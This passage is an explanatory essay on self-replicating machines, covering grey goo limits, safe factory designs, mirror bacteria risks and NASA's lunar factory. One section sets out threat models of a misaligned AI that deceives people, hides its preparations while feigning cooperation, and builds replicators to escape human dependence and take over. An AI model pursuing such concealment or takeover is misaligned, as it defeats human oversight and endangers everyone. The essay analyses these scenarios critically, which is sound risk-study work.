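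Replicators also need the right mix of elements. The designs on paper in 2000 contained between 4 and 8 percent sulphur by weight, while the human body, which Freitas used to represent living matter, contains about 0.2 percent. A replicator built that way could take up to 41 times as long to make each copy because it would have to collect enough sulphur, which would stretch the three hours to about five days. This limit is weak because a different design might need less sulphur.

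Energy is easier to find. A square metre of land carries about 10 kilograms of living matter, which holds ten times as much usable energy as that area receives from strong sunlight in eight hours. Ordinary rock holds almost none, so Freitas worried about the biosphere rather than the Earth's crust.

### Waste heat as a brake and a warning

Freitas relied most on heat as the limit. Breaking and remaking chemical bonds wastes energy, and he adopted a later estimate of Drexler's that building a kilogram of carbon-rich machinery would release about 100 megajoules (MJ) unless the designer had made efficiency a priority. Burning a kilogram of wood releases about 19 MJ.

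The Earth sheds heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. In Freitas's simplified model, without clouds or greenhouse gases, sunlight alone holds the surface at 281 kelvin, or 8 °C. Suppose the replicators release E joules while their population doubles for the last time. To keep the surface no hotter than T kelvin, that doubling must take at least this many seconds:

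t = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

The first term in the denominator is the heat, in watts, that the Earth radiates at temperature T, and the second is the heat it receives from the Sun. The difference is what the replicators can add. Freitas's minimum times for the last doubling look like this:

| Surface temperature | At 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
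| 27 °C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Heat limits how fast replicators can work, because too much of it destroys their food. Above 100 °C the water in living things boils away, and wood and paper can catch fire at a little over 200 °C. Heat would also reveal an outbreak. Freitas judged that climate scientists would notice at once when warming reached about four degrees, the top row of the table. From this he calculated his best-known figure, that an outbreak cool enough to stay near that threshold would take about 20 months to finish.

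He also worked through a faster case, in which the surface warms to 27 °C. The first 95 or so doublings take less than three hours and produce about 50 million tonnes of replicators, which is only 0.001 percent of the mass of the biosphere. By then they give off as much heat as the temperature limit allows, so the remaining 17 doublings take about seven months. Nearly all the biosphere would still be intact when the heat became obvious.

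A still slower outbreak might produce too little heat to detect, but it would take many years, and plants would partly grow back. Freitas estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's living matter each year to outpace regrowth.

In May 2000, the programmer Hal Finney posted a critique, *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000), to an internet mailing list. He welcomed the numbers but thought the 20-month scenario "absurd", because it assumes that replicators would hold back to avoid detection while they consumed the planet. People would notice the loss of New York even if the global temperature had not changed. The objection implies that the outbreak would probably take less than 20 months, but also that people could detect it without a climate record. Freitas himself recommended using infrared satellites to look for local hot spots.

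Finney's objection to the figure of 100 MJ is more serious. Freitas defended the figure by arguing that early designs would be wasteful and that digesting many kinds of food needs complicated chemistry. But somebody who wanted replicators to spread unnoticed would design them to give off little heat, and Freitas's own figure for plants was 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon. Finney pointed out that at 10 MJ, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks.

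He overstated the speed when he added that everything would be over in minutes at 0.1 MJ, the best efficiency Drexler thought possible. He took that from a calculation that ignores heat and assumes replicators copy themselves every second, a rate Freitas had called probably unachievable. Even at 0.1 MJ, the last doubling would take about three hours at 27 °C.

The heat estimate has another weakness, which Finney did not raise. For the last doubling to take 20 months, it has to release about 5 × 10²³ joules, which is what turning the entire biosphere into machines at 100 MJ per kilogram would release. By Freitas's own carbon estimate, less than a quarter of the biosphere could become machines. Building all 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of them would release about 1.2 × 10²³ joules, close to what he says burning the whole biosphere would yield. At four degrees of warming, the Earth could shed that much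 heat in about five months. The seven-month case would fall to about four weeks, or to less than three days with Finney's 10 MJ. The wind would then limit how fast an outbreak could spread from a single site, and would need about a month to spread the machines.

This correction weakens the argument that there would be plenty of time to respond more than it weakens the argument for early detection. Whatever their efficiency, a global population of replicators would give off an enormous amount of heat, which would become visible while most of the biosphere was still there. But a few weeks would be long enough to respond only if the means of responding already existed.

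### Replicators in the sea, the air and on rock

Freitas went on to ask whether replicators could multiply somewhere else first and attack the biosphere afterwards, when they were already numerous.

"Grey plankton" would live on the seabed and feed on the frozen methane there, which holds at least ten times as much carbon as all living things. Freitas thought that instruments available in 2000 could detect the warming of the bottom water once the replicators weighed about 20,000 tonnes in total, by which point they would have used less than a billionth of the carbon available to them. Detecting them this way would require someone to be monitoring the deep ocean.

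"Grey lichen" would grow on bare rock, built from silicon, aluminium and other common elements and powered by sunlight. Even if it covered all the land and caught sunlight efficiently, it would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere. Regular sampling of soil and rock should detect it well before then.

The most alarming variant is "grey dust", airborne replicators that would consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, take all four from the air, and run on sunlight. Freitas estimates that each would be about half a micrometre across and would copy itself in about 46 minutes. Starting from one, they would block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2.0 days, which would leave about three and a half hours to respond if people first noticed the dimming at 1 percent.

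Once the dust had made the sky opaque, additional replicators would get no light to power them, so growth would slow from exponential to steady. Freitas called this limit on growth the "opacity brake". It would take effect only when the ground was already dark, and he estimated that using up the rest of the carbon in the air would then take another 72 days.

He proposed catching the dust in a net spread by tiny robots that do not copy themselves. A million sites around the world would each launch 88 kilograms of these robots, which would spread a mesh finer than the dust over the whole planet and draw it down through the atmosphere in about a day. In a second message, Finney replied that the dust was "an amazingly virulent threat" and that the net did not look promising. The robots would also have to clean the lungs of every animal and every patch of ground, and if they missed any dust they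 would have to start again. By Freitas's figures, a single surviving replicator could darken the sky again in two days.

Earlier detection would help somewhat. Freitas suggested that improved versions of the dust monitors used in chip factories might find the replicators at less than a hundred-millionth of their final mass. That would leave about 14 hours to respond instead of three and a half, which is still far too little time to design and build 88,000 tonnes of robots, so the net would have to be ready beforehand.

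The best protection against grey dust may be that nobody can make it. Freitas said it would be very difficult to build a replicator from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen alone, and Finney doubted that it was possible. Those four elements made up 91 percent of one component design that Freitas examined, but less than 40 percent of each of two others.

Freitas thought the highest near-term risk came from a much simpler replicator that eats only one uniform, energy-rich material. His example was the rubber in tyres and the tar in asphalt. Vehicles would carry the replicators from road to road. He estimated the world's road asphalt at 3 × 10¹³ kilograms, about 0.6 percent of the mass of the biosphere. This would be a disaster for transport rather than for life on Earth, but such a replicator wouldn't need to digest everything, which is the hardest engineering problem.

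### Whether defenders could act on the warning

Finney complained that Freitas treated detection as the hard part and defence as comparatively easy. Freitas did give reasons for expecting defenders to win. Defenders could make large numbers of robots in advance, and those robots could concentrate on attacking while the replicators had to copy themselves and survive at the same time. Wrecking a complicated machine also usually takes less effort than building one.

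Freitas also gave a condition for holding a population of replicators steady. If a replicator copies itself in time τ and a defending robot takes time t to find and disable one, the defenders need a total mass of at least t/τ times that of the replicators. If t is a tenth of τ, one tonne of defenders can hold ten tonnes of replicators steady. As with any replicator, removal has to keep pace with growth. The mass required depends on t, which nobody has measured, though Freitas expected it to be much smaller than τ.

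The hardest case to defend against is a deliberate attack, in which someone could release replicators that multiply quietly up to a set number, then stop copying themselves and start destroying. Defenders would then lose most of their advantages in efficiency and destructive power, and would have only their preparations to rely on. Monitoring the planet's heat would not help much, because the attacker would never need enough replicators to warm the planet.

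Freitas therefore sketched a surveillance system that would visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. It would need about 10²¹ robots, which together would fill only 1,000 cubic metres and use about a thousandth of the power that humanity used at the time. He calculated that the robots would find a milligram of hostile replicators in a large redwood tree within a tenth of a second.

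Finney saw a mismatch between the defenders' machines, which can enter and inspect every cell on the planet, and the attackers' replicators, which are less efficient than green plants. By the time anyone could build such a defensive system, he wrote, grey goo could have destroyed the world ten times over. Freitas had explicitly assumed that both sides had comparable technology, which makes the comparison fair but not necessarily realistic. An attacker needs only a replicator that works, while the defenders need a planetary system that works nearly everywhere before the replicator is released.

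### Factories that cannot run wild

The calculations concern what would happen if somebody released such a machine. Drexler later argued that people could have molecular manufacturing without making one.

Drexler's early proposals included replication because a single assembler is too slow. Placing a million atoms per second, it would need more than a trillion years to make a kilogram of diamond. A manufacturer therefore needs vast numbers of assemblers, and letting them copy themselves seemed the quickest way to get them. But the assembling machines do not have to move freely. In 1992 Drexler described a factory in which they are fixed in place, as on a production line. In Freitas and Merkle's summary of the design, ten stages of progressively larger machinery join small organic molecules into an object of about a kilogram in about an hour.

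Such a factory could make the parts for a second one, so capacity could still grow exponentially, but people would have to decide to build each new factory and supply the feedstock and power. Its owners would keep its closure low, in the sense used for other replicators.

Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, and Drexler set out this case in "Safe exponential manufacturing", published in the journal *Nanotechnology* in June 2004. Freitas and Merkle drew on it in their own argument against a general ban. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody could build a free-living replicator, though "with great difficulty and little incentive", and said that the law should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous one. They considered weapons made with molecular manufacturing a more pressing concern, because these would be easier to build and would attract more money. *The stealth threat*, a later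 interview with Drexler in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also opens with terrorism, war and control over people's lives.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix co-founded, explained why an accident is so unlikely. Freitas and Merkle quote its list of five abilities that grey goo would have to combine in one tiny package:

- moving through the environment;
- a shell that keeps out ultraviolet light and unwanted chemicals;
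- a complete set of blueprints, with a computer to read them;
- a metabolism that turns random chemicals into simple feedstock;
- fabrication of new machinery from that feedstock.

A factory needs fabrication, but its fabricators would stop working if someone removed or unplugged them. It does not need to move around or digest raw material, and a fault would not give it those abilities. The Center concluded that molecular manufacturing poses "absolutely no risk" of creating grey goo by accident. The reasoning is sound for factories of the kind Drexler described, but the conclusion is too strong for a technology that does not exist, especially if an experimenter has deliberately combined four of the five abilities. Freitas had reached a similar view in 2000, writing that replicators able to eat the biosphere would emerge only after a long, deliberate effort or from deliberate experiments in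 artificial life.

Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, made the same case for a large, self-contained factory under central control, which they said "would pose no inherent danger". That claim covers the factory but not its products. A factory that can build almost anything could presumably build parts of a free-living replicator unless its controls prevented it, so safety depends on those controls.

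A machine that does replicate can also be designed so that it cannot survive in the wild. In the "broadcast architecture" that Merkle proposed, the replicator carries no blueprint. An outside transmitter sends every instruction, and copying stops when the signal stops. Because von Neumann's description is no longer inside the machine, offspring cannot inherit a damaged one. In a "vitamin architecture", the replicator depends on parts that nature does not provide. Freitas and Merkle describe a system that uses both. Tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces assemble more arms, doubling their number each time, until the surfaces are full. The arms need ready-made parts, outside power and a stream of control signals, so a spilled arm would do nothing.

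The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, included such features in a set of voluntary guidelines, whose draft version 3.7 is dated June 2000. The central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The institute also discouraged designs that could evolve, asked developers to make replicating systems traceable, and suggested making replicators depend on artificial fuels or vitamins. It also suggested encrypting a replicator's instructions, so that a copying error would make them meaningless instead of producing a slightly different machine.

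These measures work well against accidents and mutation but do little against a builder who chooses to leave them out. Voluntary guidelines bind only the people who accept them. By 2006 Freitas wanted national and international law, backed by economic sanctions, to prohibit replicators that were not inherently safe.

The retreat was also partly a matter of public relations. Foresight Institute's press release for the 2004 article, *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), called the fear of grey goo "overactive". Finney had already suspected in 2000 that the institute had made a political decision to play the danger down. Drexler's supporters had reason to want the subject dropped, since it frightened people away from the research they hoped to see. Their motive is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not make a factory bolted to a bench any more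 able to forage for materials.

### Whether anyone could build an assembler

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, went further than Drexler and argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could not work at all. He wrote that an assembler would have to hold many atoms at once to control a chemical reaction fully, and that so many manipulators would not fit in a space a billionth of a metre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the manipulators, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem.

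Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that grip every atom. Enzymes and ribosomes build complicated molecules without them, he said, by bringing reactive molecules together in the right position, and an assembler would do the same under mechanical control. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, Smalley argued that enzymes need water and that chemistry in water cannot make most of the materials Drexler wanted. Drexler answered that his machines would use a different chemistry that didn't need water, and Smalley asked what that chemistry was.

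Living cells show that tiny replicators are possible, so Smalley could not have ruled them all out. But if he was right about water, an artificial replicator would be made of much the same soft materials as a bacterium. It would dry out and boil like one, and it would compete with organisms that have had billions of years to improve. This would remove the especially frightening part of Drexler's grey goo scenario, a replicator too tough for nature to deal with. The remaining threat would be more like an engineered germ, which can still do serious harm.

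No experiment settled the dispute. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency of such systems from theory, and recommended experiments. Freitas's figures of 100 seconds per copy and 100 MJ per kilogram are predictions of this kind, so they warrant only limited confidence. Most of what people call nanotechnology does not help to test them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that carbon nanotubes and DNA origami, which folds DNA into small shapes, do not let anyone manufacture large objects by following a program.

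In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on the question for the British government. They had found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating mechanical nanomachines in the foreseeable future, and no serious interest in doing so among mainstream scientists or companies. They advised regulators to worry more about manufactured nanoparticles, which factories were already producing and whose effects on lungs and ecosystems were poorly known. This was sensible advice about where to spend money in 2004, but the academies had only failed to see a way to build such machines, not shown that they could never be built.

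### Who would want to build one

By the end of 2004, most of those involved agreed that grey goo would not arise by accident, though they had not shown that it was physically impossible. The remaining argument against it was that nobody would have both the ability and a reason to build a free-living replicator.

The first half of this argument is persuasive for grey goo in the strict sense. Freitas and Merkle quote a passage in which the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw almost no military value and no commercial value in it. Grey goo would make nothing for a company to sell and would destroy the company's customers, and a country that used it as a weapon would be destroyed too.

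This argument is less persuasive for replicators with a built-in limit. A design that multiplies to a set number and then starts destroying things would have obvious military uses, and states have wanted replicating weapons before. Competent people in the secret Soviet biological programme produced large quantities of smallpox, even though it can spread back to whoever releases it.

The Center named two groups who might release grey goo anyway. Blackmailers could threaten to, since cleaning up even one outbreak would be expensive and disruptive. Hobbyists might do it for the challenge, as many people have done with computer viruses. Most people who release a virus could not have written it. They use code that somebody more skilled has published, so one capable person who means no harm can equip many others. A published design for a free-living replicator could spread the same way once the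 tools to build it were common.

Freitas and Merkle argue that free-living replicators are undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary, but concede that this "does not imply that they cannot be built, or that nobody will build them". Few people would want to build them, which is good protection while only a few laboratories have the skill. That protection weakens as the skill spreads, whether through better tools or through an AI system that can do the designing.

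## Replicators designed by a misaligned AI

Companies and armies have little reason to build free-living replicators, but a misaligned AI might have a reason. An AI system depends on people for chips and electricity, which would be its main weakness if it had a goal that people would want to stop. Grey goo would not remove this dependence, because it builds only copies of itself. A more useful replicator would be a tiny factory that first multiplies and then builds what the AI specifies, using air, sunlight and whatever else is nearby.

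Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, did the most to develop this scenario.

### The scenario from 2008 to 2025

In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that thinks far faster than people but starts with only an internet connection. It needs what he called "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the physical world on a large scale and at something like its own speed. In his example, the AI works out how to design proteins, orders some from commercial laboratories, and gets someone to combine them through payment or deception. This produces a crude molecular machine that can follow instructions. The AI uses it to build successively better machines until it has the kind of nanotechnology Drexler described. Yudkowsky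 guessed that this might take about a week.

He chose molecular machines because they work fast and could copy themselves, since atoms are a ready supply of identical parts. He did not claim to know which route would work, and he expected an AI to try another if one was blocked.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a much larger audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his version, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate, and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it. Replication matters most during this preparation, because a weapon that copies itself needs only a microscopic starting stock, which the AI could spread around the world too thinly for anyone to notice. Bostrom also listed routes that need no new technology, such as manipulating politics and financial markets or hacking existing weapons, though he thought they might be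 slower.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from AI at or above human level, tells a shorter version of the story. The AI builds "diamondoid bacteria" that live on sunlight and the elements of the air, much as Freitas's grey dust would. They spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky called this a lower bound because he thought a system much more intelligent than he is should be able to do at least this well.

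In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They moved the argument about nanotechnology to an online supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. The book's takeover story does not assume that the AI can build things atom by atom.

### What the AI would need

For the replicator scenario to happen, the AI would have to do all of the following:

- design molecular machines that work outside a simulation, including at least one that can copy itself;
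- learn from physical experiments wherever existing theory and data are not accurate enough;
- get a first foothold in laboratories, through people or robots that will handle materials for it;
- hide the project until nobody can stop it;
- finish before its developers find out what it wants or somebody builds a rival system.

The AI would have difficulty working both quickly and secretly. It could speed up the research by running many experiments at once, but that takes more equipment, more orders and more people who might ask questions. A small project would be easier to hide, but it would take longer and give developers more time to notice that something was wrong.

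Some critics of the 2008 scenario objected that a few days' delivery of protein is far too little material to compete with governments and armies, but it would be enough if it produced one working replicator. A microgram of replicators that doubled every hour, the rate Yudkowsky and Soares give for machines like Drexler's, would become a thousand tonnes in about 50 hours if nothing limited their growth.

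However, replication does not help anyone build the first copy, whether the builder is an AI or one of Joy's small groups of attackers. The claim that the AI could build it quickly therefore has to rest on the AI's intelligence.

### Whether the argument depends on replication

In the 2008 chapter, the AI's plan depends on replication, because without it the first molecular machine would remain a speck in a beaker. By 2025, the authors were writing in the supplement that nanotechnology "illustrates" how a superintelligence with a small lead could probably find some technology for taking over, but that this guess "isn't critical" to their case. They think people would lose to a superintelligence even if no such technology existed.

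Somebody can therefore reject diamond bacteria and still accept the rest of the book's argument. But this also makes the argument harder to check, because chemists can examine a proposal for a particular machine but not the claim that a much more intelligent system would find something at least as powerful.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the general claim with the history of invention. They point out that countless aircraft designs failed before one worked, and that a single working design was enough. They add that sceptics have often been right that a technology was further off than its enthusiasts thought, but have tended to be wrong when they said that something physically possible would never happen. That is a fair reading of the history, but the replicator scenario depends on timing. An AI with a few months' lead needs a technology it can develop in that time, and the history of aircraft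 suggests that sceptics are often right about how long a technology will take.

An AI that wanted to do without people would need machines that can make more machines, but they would not have to be microscopic. If it killed everyone without replacing their work, it would soon run out of electricity and spare parts. If it could not build molecular replicators, it would need ordinary robots and factories, which would be slower, or it would have to keep people alive and working for it.

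### The state of diamond-based nanotechnology

The most detailed criticism of the 2022 version is *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), which examines how far research on such machines had got. titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist who simulates nanoscale systems professionally but disclaimed special expertise in this field. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had done experimental work in the field, helped with the assessment.

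The closest real research is on mechanosynthesis, building a structure by pushing atoms or small molecules into place with a very fine tip. Experimenters have moved and placed single atoms this way, mostly on silicon, using carefully cleaned surfaces in a vacuum, whereas diamond bacteria would have to operate in the open air. Nobody had built even a small working part out of diamond, let alone anything like Freitas's smallest replicator, which has 70 million atoms. titotal concluded that an AI would need a long programme of laboratory work to get from this research to diamond bacteria, and so was very unlikely to do it quickly and in secret. The investigation covers one proposed method of attack, and titotal did not present it as a refutation of AI risk in general.

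Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that slow progress by people doesn't mean a superintelligence would also be slow. Only a few groups with little money ever worked on diamond mechanosynthesis. Their record shows that the first steps are difficult, but not how many experiments a much better researcher would need.

The amount of testing a replicator needs matters more than how fast the AI thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and they do not expect the testing to take very long. Suppose a project would take people ten years, half spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. At 10,000 times the speed, the thinking would take about four and a half hours, but the experiments would still take five years. To finish in a month, the AI would have to cut the experimental time by a factor of 60. It could choose better experiments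 or run them in parallel, but running 60 at once would take about 60 times the equipment.

### How far simulation could replace experiments

An AI could avoid much of the waiting if it could test its designs in a computer. But *For FAI: Is "Molecular Nanotechnology" putting our best foot forward?*, an earlier forum post by someone who designs arrangements of atoms for a living, argues that a lack of intelligence is not the only obstacle, because the calculations become unmanageable as the number of atoms grows.

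Solving the equations of quantum mechanics exactly takes an amount of work that, in general, grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations. In the standard form of the most popular one, density functional theory, the work grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, N:

work ∝ N³

Ten times as many atoms therefore need about a thousand times as much computation. Going from 1,000 atoms to 70 million multiplies the computation by 70,000³, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, for a single fixed arrangement of atoms. Simulating their motion requires time steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so simulating a replicator that takes 100 seconds to copy itself would require about 10¹⁷ steps.

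A sensible designer would not simulate every atom of a replicator, just as engineers do not simulate every atom of an aeroplane. An AI could test each part separately and use faster approximations where they are accurate enough. Like Drexler, it could also choose stiff, simple parts whose behaviour is easy to predict.

Machine learning also provides shortcuts. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to ask how anyone knew that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, which means working out a protein's shape from its sequence. They asked less often after AlphaFold 2, an AI system made by Google DeepMind, began predicting the shapes of most proteins accurately. This removed one objection to the 2008 scenario. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had measured over several decades, and no comparable collection exists for diamond tools.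 An AI that wanted such a collection would have to make the measurements, unless it could calculate the answers accurately enough from theory.

### What living cells prove

Yudkowsky and Soares answer doubts about feasibility mainly by pointing out that molecular replicators already exist. The supplement describes algae as solar-powered factories a thousandth of a millimetre across that can double in number in less than a day. Their ribosomes can assemble a vast range of proteins, which can help make other materials such as bone and wood.

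They also argue that living things are far from the best possible machines. Evolution works through small changes, each of which usually has to be useful by itself to spread, so it rarely finds designs that need several changes at once. By their count, freely rotating wheels have evolved only three times, always at the scale of molecules. Evolution also builds mainly with proteins, which fold under weak forces, so they are easy to modify but not very strong. Engineers can start again with a different plan and stronger materials, which is how people built aircraft that carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds.

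The algae prove that something microscopic can reproduce using sunlight and common materials, but they are much weaker evidence that a replicator could be built from diamond. The forum post *grey goo is unlikely* repeats Smalley's argument that an assembler would need "something very much like an enzyme", which would make the AI's replicators more like bacteria than diamond robots. Another post, *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, objects that a material can be strong under one kind of load and weak under another. For example, a large diamond crystal withstands impact less well than some materials made of protein.

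A population of algae that doubles every day could in theory cover the planet within a few months. Algae have not done so because viruses kill them, small animals eat them, and they run short of nutrients. Fast replicators are therefore possible, but other organisms usually keep them in check. An AI's replicator would have to escape those checks to be catastrophic, though it might not need to be made of diamond to do so.

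### Why scientists fear mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. Nobody has made one, and it could not evolve from existing life because too many molecules would have to change at once.

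In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria. They included two Nobel laureates and several people who had hoped to create such bacteria themselves. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) write in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that most of the group initially doubted that the risk was serious.

The first concern about mirror bacteria is infection. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and might not recognise the reversed shapes. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells inspect, and have not reliably triggered antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often get through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy body usually clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. The same concern applies to many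 species of animals and plants.

The second concern is that mirror bacteria would have few natural enemies. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, but some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues judge that many environments contain enough of these for the bacteria to grow.

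Such an organism could spread even if it grew more slowly than ordinary bacteria. Suppose the ordinary bacteria in a pond would double every day if nothing killed them, but viruses and predators kill them just as fast, so their number stays level. A mirror bacterium that multiplies at half their rate because it finds less food, but dies at only a tenth of their rate, would double its population every two and a half days. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

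The group does not think people could remove mirror bacteria once they were widespread. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems, and the bacteria would keep evolving. The group also doubts that making the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, the biological version of a "vitamin architecture", would be enough. Evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and someone else could remove it.

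Mirror bacteria would be dangerous because the usual causes of death are missing, so their reproduction number would stay above 1 in many places at once. They would not need any intelligence to spread this way, and an accident would be enough to start it. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist at Yale and one of the authors, told the American Association of Immunologists that the result could be devastating if mirror bacteria "unintentionally got out of control" (AAI 2025).

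### What mirror bacteria show about the AI scenario

If the warning is right, a designer could build at least one dangerous replicator that evolution could never produce, and it would need no exotic materials or new chemistry of the kind that Smalley disputed. That would support Yudkowsky and Soares on an important point.

The same example is also evidence against rapid invention. Designers can study living bacteria as complete working models, yet nobody has assembled even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts. A 2025 article in Think Global Health, by some of the same scientists as the *Science* paper, estimated that mirror bacteria might become possible in 10 to 30 years. An AI might shorten that time considerably, but nobody has shown that it could reduce decades to a week.

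Mirror bacteria would also be a poor substitute for the replicators in Yudkowsky's scenario. They would not run power stations or make chips, and nobody could order them to stop. An AI that released them would risk killing the people it still depended on. It might release them anyway if it had already replaced those people or did not care about its own survival, but the bacteria would not make it independent of humans. That would require replicators that follow instructions, which are much harder to design.

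### Doubts and decisions since 2024

The main scientific doubt is whether a mirror bacterium could infect people. The Russian-language news site KZ24 reported in *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026) that, according to British science advisers, reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. This is because many germs rely on molecules that fit those of their host. Adamala and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a bacterium might not need such molecules if it could enter through a small wound and grow in the body's fluids with little resistance. Researchers can study some of this safely by testing how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

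There is more agreement about what to do. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, totaling nearly $4 million, for work aiming to design, construct and "safely deploy" mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). After a February 2025 meeting at Asilomar, California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The Think Global Health article identified no remaining research that aimed to create mirror bacteria.

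This restraint is mostly voluntary, and the same authors argue that it has to become lasting policy. In the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise the United States to start work on legislation and treaties now because they take a long time. They treat countermeasures as a limited fallback. The US National Academies held a workshop on the field's science, benefits, risks and governance, and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

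The hardest policy problem is deciding which research to restrict. Individual mirror molecules may make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and even the scientists who want a ban on mirror organisms want that research to continue. They want work to stop before anyone has a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. Regulators have not decided which earlier steps to restrict or how to enforce the limits.

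Detection is at an early stage. Researchers at the universities of Strathclyde and Durham have proposed using fluorescent dyes that would bind to a cell's molecules and emit light with a distinctive polarisation, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast's *Τι είναι η «καθρεφτική ζωή»* (2026). They have yet to demonstrate the method and plan to do so with harmless organisms. A working test could reveal an outbreak but would not provide a way to reverse it.

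For this reason, most of the proposals focus on preventing the first organism. Adamala and colleagues want anyone who tries to make one to face several difficult, expensive and slow steps, and they suggest monitoring purchases of some of the materials. KZ24 reported that *The Economist* had also called for limits on AI systems that could help with such work. Controls on materials and laboratories would also hinder a misaligned AI, as long as it depended on people for supplies.

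## Factories and robots that build more of themselves

A misaligned AI could also stop depending on people by using machines of ordinary size, if robots could run the mines, power stations and chip plants and build more of each. Engineers began studying industries like this decades ago, for reasons unrelated to AI risk. In 1980, NASA sponsored one of the most detailed designs, for a factory on the Moon.

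### The lunar factory of 1980

NASA wanted to make very large projects in space affordable. According to Freitas and Merkle, in 1979 an advisory group considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tonnes of equipment. A plant that made only solar cells would take 6,000 years, while one that could also copy itself would take less than 20. The next year, Robert Frosch, who ran the agency, joined its summer study on automation and insisted that somebody look at full self-replication, which the study's leaders had informally decided to avoid. Four participants left their team to do it.

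Their design appears in the proceedings that Freitas and Gilbreath edited. A 100-tonne "seed" lands on the Moon and unpacks itself over a year into a disc 120 metres across. It has these parts:

| Part | What it does | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | Tell the robots where they are | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into basalt slabs for a floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
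| Chemical plants | Extract useful materials from soil | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication | Casts and cuts parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | Puts machines together, installs and mends them | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | Directs everything | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Covers the disc and supplies its power | 22 |
| Total | | 63–146 |

The mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the disc and bring the soil to hoppers at its edge. Inside, chemical plants use acid to separate the soil into metals and other materials. Casting robots pour these into moulds, lasers trim the results, and assembly robots join the parts. Mobile robots then install new machines at the rim. The mining robots tip the waste back along the inner side of the pit. The paving robots can then lay more floor on it, so the disc and its roof of solar cells spread outwards.

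The team called this a proof of principle and its numbers crude estimates. The figure for the chemical plants alone varies five-fold. The total also excludes the three tonnes listed in brackets for electronics.

### How fast the factory would grow

The team assumed that a seed would produce its own mass in new machinery every working year. In its growth table, one working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory has to stop for the two-week lunar night. The first working year goes on setting up. After that, if each seed builds one copy a year, the time T needed to reach N seeds is:

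T = 1 + log₂ N

Ten working years therefore give 512 seeds. Growth could be faster if all the existing machines worked together on the next copy, because N seeds would finish it in 1/N of a year:

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

For large N this sum is close to ln N + 0.58, so the factory grows by a factor of about 2.7 each working year instead of 2. After ten working years there are then about 12,400 seeds.

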